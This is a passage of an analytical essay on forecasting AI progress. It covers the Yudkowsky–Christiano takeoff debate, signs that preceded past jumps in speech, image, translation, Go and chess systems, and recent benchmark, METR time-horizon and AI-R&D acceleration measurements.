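Yudkowsky thinks such explanations are too easy to find afterwards, because whatever happens, people can look back and identify earlier systems that seem to lead up to it. Most of AlphaGo's parts already existed, so its technical predecessors are easy to list, but they did not form a smooth series of ever stronger Go players. A system can share nearly all of its technology with a later one and still have only a small fraction of the later system's effect. Similarly, a chain reaction in a nuclear reactor dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but keeps growing if it leads to 1.001.

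He also worried that people could choose the scale with hindsight. Christiano had measured improvement in stones, and someone who tries enough scales will usually find one on which the past looks orderly. Christiano replied that his "stone" was a fixed number of Elo points and that the graph he used dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. His reply addresses the suspicion about that graph, but the general problem remains, since his own estimate roughly doubled when he changed his method.

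Yudkowsky's best evidence is that he could not remember AI researchers announcing a year in advance that they were about to beat the professionals. There had been warnings, such as Clark and Storkey's remark about combining their network with tree search, but these did not include a date. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that if Go programs kept gaining the usual one dan a year, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

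Opinions changed quickly after DeepMind published AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui. Just before the match against Lee Sedol, two public forecasting sites put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 65%. Yudkowsky recalled that a group of especially accurate forecasters had put it at 20%.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes a related argument by Gwern. Go programs that used only tree search had stopped improving before AlphaGo, even if AlphaGo can be described as returning Go to its long-term trend. In Gwern's view, a long trend is made of many S-shaped curves, one for each method, and it continues only if somebody finds the next method in time. Anyone who extended the Go trend across the plateau was therefore relying on an invention they could not yet name. That invention arrived in Go, but this does not mean that one will arrive in time in other fields.

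Yudkowsky admitted that he could not have predicted in 2015 that Go would be the field to break its trend. At most, he could have bet that some trends in a larger collection would break upwards. His view is a good reason to keep forecasts uncertain, but it doesn't help anyone decide which field to watch. Christiano offered to bet on almost any measurable quantity, but the two struggled to find one they disagreed about.

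They found a bet two months later. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that by 2025 an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded.

Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so it favours his view by a factor of two, which is modest evidence. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder. Christiano had warned beforehand that the bet would not test his ideas about trends, since there was no trend to extend and few people had worked on automated theorem proving. But he expects jumps where there has been little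 earlier investment, so the result fits his explanation of Go better than it fits his forecast.

### Six signs in five fields

Yudkowsky's objection suggests that a fairer test of explanations would use only what people could have known by a chosen date before each break. The table does this for the four breaks that neural networks caused, and for chess just before AlphaZero, when the leading method was about to change without a break in the rating curve.

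| Sign | Speech, end of 2010 | Images, mid-2012 | Translation, end of 2015 | Go, end of 2015 | Chess, November 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent method on a plateau | Yes | No | No, but slow | Yes | No |
| Challenger improving faster below the record | On easier tests | On easier tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Challenger's method already successful on a related task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
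| Low earlier investment | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| New large dataset | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Short or broken record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. Image classification is marked "partly" for low investment because many university groups worked on it, but only four teams entered the 2011 contest. In Go, the server that compared programs with each other was down for three years, but programs still had ranks on another server throughout.

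**Plateaus.** The best systems had barely improved for years before the jumps in speech recognition and Go. Before the other jumps, the old methods were still improving in image classification, and improving slowly in translation. Two other plateaus ended without a jump. In the 1990s, the handicap at which Go programs could beat young trainees stayed the same for three years, then fell again without a major change of method. The top chess rating hardly moved from 2008 to 2013, then rose again at its old pace, years before Stockfish adopted a neural network.

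The count is rough, because the prize rules may explain the Go standstill of the 1990s and the speech plateau was partly due to a lack of tests. But it gives little reason to treat a plateau as a sign that a jump is coming. Researchers may be about to replace the method, or they may only need a few more years to improve it.

**A faster challenger.** The best of these signs was a rival method that was improving faster than the leading one. By the end of 2015, neural networks were clearly catching up in Go and translation. Before the jumps in speech and image recognition, they had shown rapid gains only on easier tests, such as identifying single sounds or traffic signs. In chess, published networks were still hundreds of Elo points behind when AlphaZero overtook Stockfish. The sign therefore gave no warning of the change of method, though its absence correctly suggested that no large jump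 was coming.

False alarms are harder to count here because people record the best system at each date and rarely go back to collect the scores of a method that improved quickly and then stalled in second place. Such cases must exist, but most are missing from the evidence. Even successful challengers slow down, as the translation network tested by Koehn and Knowles did.

**Success on a related task.** Neural networks had already succeeded at a related task in all five cases, so earlier success does not distinguish chess from the other four. It was a better guide to which method would take over than to how much the record would improve.

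The sign could also appear far too early. Convolutional networks were already the best method for reading handwritten digits in 1998, with error rates of 0.7 to 0.8%, but they did not win at recognising photographs until 14 years later. In 2014, networks had just succeeded with speech and images, but they brought no jump in question answering, at least in the short run. The sign became more useful after 2012, when networks had succeeded in two large and quite different fields within about a year.

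**Low investment** clearly preceded the jump only in Go. Governments and large companies had funded speech recognition and translation research for decades, yet both fields departed from their earlier trends when neural networks arrived. That counts against a strong version of Christiano's explanation, in which well-funded fields never depart from trend.

A weaker version of the claim, that investment limits the size of a jump, fits the cases better. The estimates for speech and translation are all below ten years of progress, and the jump in chess was even smaller. But the estimates for Go overlap with those for speech and translation, so these cases don't establish whether the weaker version is true.

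**A new dataset** was a clear early sign of a jump only in image classification. ImageNet appeared in 2009, three years before AlexNet, which gave people time to see that image classifiers could now learn from far more examples. In speech recognition, the much larger training sets of 2004 led to steady progress with the old method but not to a new one. Translation had large collections of text before neural networks could make good use of them. A large dataset probably helps a method that can learn from it, but it doesn't show that such a method exists.

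**Short or broken records** are the sign that fits the table best, since they were at least partly present before all four breaks and absent in chess. However, this sign may reflect how progress was measured more than progress itself. AI Impacts notes that the PASCAL contest had run since 2005, but its pictures and scoring differed from ImageNet's, so its results can't be used to extend ImageNet's short record. Across AI Impacts' 38 trends, only 20 of the 88 jumps stood out clearly from the earlier data. In the other 68, the previous trend was too irregular to make the jump convincing.

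A short record can also result from low interest in a task, because people keep careful records when many competitors want to know who is ahead. In that case, the short record should not count as evidence separate from low investment.

With six signs and only five cases, one good match is not very surprising. If a coin toss had decided every entry in the table, there would be a 17% chance that at least one sign was present before all four breaks and absent in chess. The real entries also depend partly on judgment, which makes a chance match more likely. The case for the challenger sign is stronger than for the others because it rests on a mechanism, the one in the rocket example, as well as on the pattern in the table.

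### Knowledge at the time and hindsight

Several of the best explanations for these breaks use evidence that appeared only later. The next table separates the two.

| Break | Published beforehand | Known only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, 2011 | Networks led on a small test of single sounds | They would remove a third of the errors on telephone calls |
| Images, 2012 | Networks had won contests with characters and traffic signs | A much larger network could learn well from 1.2 million photographs |
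| Translation, 2016 | Networks were close to the older systems, and one had done well in a 2015 contest | How quickly each method improved with more text |
| Go, 2016 | Networks without search had risen from about 4 or 5 kyu to 3 dan in a year | How well DeepMind's value network worked, and how much hardware it would use |
| Chess, 2017 | AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games | How far the same training method would get in chess |

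A careful reader could have predicted from the middle column that neural networks would soon challenge the best systems in the first four fields, and could have guessed that this would happen within a few years in Go and translation. The size of the improvement was much harder to estimate. A method's results on an easy test are only a rough guide to its results on a hard one, and even the Bing results had pointed to a smaller gain than the one on telephone calls.

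The middle column also reflects hindsight, because it lists only the papers that turned out to matter. In 2010 a speech researcher would have read about many other promising methods, most of which never set a record. Choosing the right one took knowledge of the field, and Moore's surveys of speech researchers showed that even specialists often chose wrong.

A fair test would take everything published in a given year, pick out the fast-improving challengers without knowing what happened next, and count how many overtook the incumbent method. The share that didn't would be the false-alarm rate, which histories of successful methods leave out. Nobody seems to have done this for the five fields. Until someone does, a fast-improving challenger is more useful for choosing which results to watch than for estimating the probability of a jump.

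### Four breaks from one change of method

The main weakness of this comparison is that the four breaks are not independent. All came from deep neural networks, and the fields shared people, ideas and equipment. Geoffrey Hinton worked on the speech networks and AlexNet, and Ilya Sutskever helped build both AlexNet and Google's first translation network. The Go networks were convolutional, like AlexNet, and many of these teams used the same kind of graphics chips.

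The four jumps are therefore more like one event that reached four fields in turn than four separate tests of a rule. A sign that appeared before all of them may reflect something particular to neural networks. For instance, large datasets were important in some of these fields because neural networks need many examples, but a different method might not.

AI Impacts' collection has a milder form of the same problem. Its 88 jumps came from only 63 events, because some events affected several records. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, broke the speed records for both passengers and weapons. But the collection covers about 21 areas of technology, so its general patterns do not depend on one invention.

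The five fields include one earlier change of method that did not involve deep learning, the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search in Go in 2006. Few people were working on Go programs, faster processors had stopped helping much, and the main contest had ended in 2000. But the new method needed no large dataset, and Crazy Stone was the first program to make it work, so there was no earlier series of ever stronger programs using it. A forecaster who relied on the challenger sign would have had no warning. Whether the change sped up progress depends on which of the older ratings one trusts, so it neither confirms the signs nor clearly refutes them.

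The links between the fields helped forecasters once neural networks had succeeded in some of them. Before 2011, forecasters had to judge whether neural networks would ever beat the best methods on a large, practical task. After the results in speech and image recognition, they could ask which field would be next, and a prediction of similar success in translation, Go or chess would have come true within about five years. But those later successes came from applying a proven method to new fields, so they are little evidence of whether anyone could recognise the next new method before its first big success.

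## Whether trends in general-purpose models can be extrapolated

Each of the five record curves follows a single task. A large language model translates, writes software and proves theorems with the same weights, so measuring its overall progress requires a scale that covers many tasks. Researchers have published two such scales since 2025. On both, the best models have improved steadily, but the rate has gone up at least once, and forecasts based on the older rate have been too low. Of the five fields, this pattern looks most like progress in speech recognition, where neural networks mainly changed the rate of improvement.

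### Joining many tests into one scale

A single test now rarely lasts long enough to show a trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best scores get so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish new models from old ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) gives examples. When FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 98% on a later set of FrontierMath problems. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results, no model scored above 21% in 2024. A model from late 2025 scored 78%, and the people who run the test now consider it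 solved.

If enough models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used this overlap in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The formula has the same form as the Elo formula, with the benchmark's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

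The fit puts GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on the joined scale. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, they would score 17%, 59% and 93%. Another step as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would add only six percentage points, because GPT-5's score is already close to 100%. The same step would still be a gain of 0.56 on the joined scale, as long as harder benchmarks were available to measure it.

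The best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A straight line through the records up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated those of the following year, probably because of the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, that month, and every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model. The researchers chose the cutoff because it was the worst possible moment for a forecast, so the small error is fairly good evidence that the trend can be extrapolated, at least over a single year.

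An automated search for the point where the trend changed most picked April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units, a factor of 1.95. This was five months before o1-preview, so if the date is right, reasoning models did not start the acceleration. However, on simulated data without any acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's models did better than the fit predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Lewis (2026) argues more fundamentally in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody can show that a gain of 0.55 units is the same improvement at 1 as at 3. If he is right, a straight line on this scale is useful for forecasting scores, but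 it doesn't establish that ability itself grows at a constant rate.

### Task length as a measure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, introduced the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

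To measure it, METR pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve for the chance of success:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where *t* is the human time, *h* the model's horizon and β the steepness of the curve. With β at 1, a model with a two-hour horizon should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The real pattern is less tidy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people who set the times also came to each task cold, like a new freelancer, so an employee who knows the project would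 often be faster.

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and gave doubling times for different periods. The table projects the horizon forward at each rate, from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 to the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026.

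| Rate fitted to models since | Doubling time | Predicted horizon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 15 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours |

By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in a November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks in the new set that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon measured on this set doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

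A 40-hour week falls between the two steeper lines in the table, closer to the steepest. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between and the starting value could be anywhere from 170 to 729 minutes. But even from the top of that range, the seven-month rate gives only 33 hours. As with speech recognition after 2015, the long-run average gave too low a forecast, and the most recent few years predicted progress more accurately.

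The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The rate could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the times for those tasks would be too short. The data needed to check this are not public.

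Doubling the time horizon also isn't equally hard everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long tasks took humans with how difficult they were for 26 models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed the easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 was at about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may therefore come from the tasks. By the same reasoning, progress since then is more impressive than it appears, because it took place on the harder part of the scale.

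### The S-curve forecast

An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated the fast rate at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizable share of the computing budget. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by November.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, went further in February and argued that a plateau fitted METR's data at least as well as continued exponential growth. They describe a model's horizon *h* as the product of two technologies:

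h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B is the ability of the base model, which comes mostly from training on large amounts of text, and R is the added effect of reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve, rising almost exponentially at first and then levelling off. If R takes off just as B levels off, their product can look like one long exponential. Gwern's account of the Go trend had the same structure, with one S-curve for each method.

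Their fit put the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, then flattens unless there is a new breakthrough. A simpler version with a single S-curve put the inflection point in June 2025, already in the past.

Both versions had smaller errors than METR's exponential on the 15 record-setting models they used. That is weak evidence, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They tested each curve on the same data they had fitted it to, and the two-part model has more adjustable parameters. They also measured errors in minutes, which gives the few longest horizons most of the weight, whereas METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons. METR had rejected S-curves because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data can greatly change the predicted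 ceiling.

Later results allow a rough check. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. In METR's data, the record was 94 minutes in April 2025 and 109 in July, so the single curve implies a ceiling of about 210 minutes. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from December 2025, was already 289 minutes, though it had a very wide margin of error and the fit did not include it.

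The same reasoning gives an approximate ceiling for the two-part model, though Ge and colleagues don't state one. The last record in their data is 173 minutes, in November 2025. At METR's old rate, that would grow to about six hours by June 2026. If base models had nearly levelled off by then, reasoning could at most double that to 12 hours, less than a third of a work week. The plateau has not appeared, and the horizon is growing faster than the exponential that Ge and colleagues thought too optimistic.

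They could reply that a breakthrough came in time, but nobody can settle that because they did not define beforehand what would count as one. Their more general point is still plausible, since exponential growth may well depend on a supply of new methods. But forecasters needed to know when the current methods would stop yielding gains, and they could not learn that from the fitted trend.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

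METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

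The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated scale built with the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The factor is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this figure could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

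*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cites an assessment that faster growth in computing power does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that about 80% of it comes from AI helping with the research, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The evaluators had seen figures on each stage of training, test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. The public version omits the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up and the analysis of possible bottlenecks.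 METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

### Jump or change of slope

Anthropic's record rose faster for a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out one unusually good model as the cause, because they keep rising at the faster rate. He thinks the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, a new family of models above Anthropic's earlier Opus line.

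A forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a substantial jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. There are too few models to tell whether there was only a change of slope or a smaller change combined with a jump. Both readings include a faster rate, so the evidence favours a change of slope, possibly with a jump as well.

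Any such jump was small by AI Impacts' measure. After a year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate, the record is 0.9 years ahead of the old trend, even if one model produced the whole gain. AlexNet was three to six years ahead, but language models were already improving quickly, so a jump of a given size equals fewer years of progress at the old rate.

The period METR used for comparison also began just before the April 2024 break on the joined scale. If both accelerations are real, the present rate is 1.95 × 1.9, or about 3.7 times that of early 2024. With the all-developer factor of 1.4, it is about 2.7 times. Both figures are products of two uncertain estimates from different sets of models, but they suggest that a straight-line extrapolation has needed correcting upwards twice in about two years.

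The next correction could be larger because AI now contributes to AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in her simple model their labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas are running out, the figure today may be nearer ten. Better models would then speed up the research that produces their successors, and a straight-line extrapolation would fall further below actual progress every year.

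Her argument depends on the speed-up growing faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop this in the next year. Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis, so outsiders can't check it for now.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

An older dispute was about whether individual abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In 2022, researchers at Google and elsewhere listed tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and called these abilities emergent. A Stanford group replied in 2023 that many of the leaps came from all-or-nothing scoring. The hypothetical speech recogniser whose errors halved every two years showed the same effect, since its accuracy on single words improved steadily while its share of perfect sentences rose late and steeply.

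Gusev and Bernal Neira describe the question as still open. It matters less for extrapolation than it first appears to. Although METR also scores each task as a success or a failure, models start to succeed at different tasks at different times, so the average over hundreds of tasks rises smoothly. The problem remains for anyone who wants to know when a model will manage a particular task, because the average doesn't show that.

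### Warning signs outsiders can still check

Some of the six signs from the five fields are easy to check for general-purpose models. Neither scale shows a plateau. Investment is very high, which should keep single jumps small according to Christiano's argument about crowded fields, and the record so far fits this. However, the records are short and discontinuous. METR's series begins in 2019, and its first three models were never tested on the newer tasks. In the January version, people had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the times for the rest were estimates.

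Success on a related task is harder to interpret when one model attempts everything. The relevant gap is now between tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment. Models were asked to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Repeating these tests on each new model would show whether the gap is closing, and might reveal a change before it appeared in the main trend.

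Laboratories now disclose little about what they train on, so outsiders learn almost nothing about new datasets. Ge and colleagues wanted to divide progress into more than two parts, but found too little public information about the leading models.

The most useful sign of a coming jump, a rival method that improves quickly while still behind the record, has also become hard to see, because laboratories now compare new methods internally and mostly release the winners. In Go and translation, researchers published results for neural networks that were still losing to the older systems. Outsiders had a weaker hint of the rise of reasoning models. People had been asking models to write out their steps for some time, but the first model trained to do so came out in September 2024, and within months reasoning models held every new record. In the Anthropic case, the company estimated a speed-up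 of at least 1.5 times in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published, but the scores that were evidence against a single step came from models that the public could not use.
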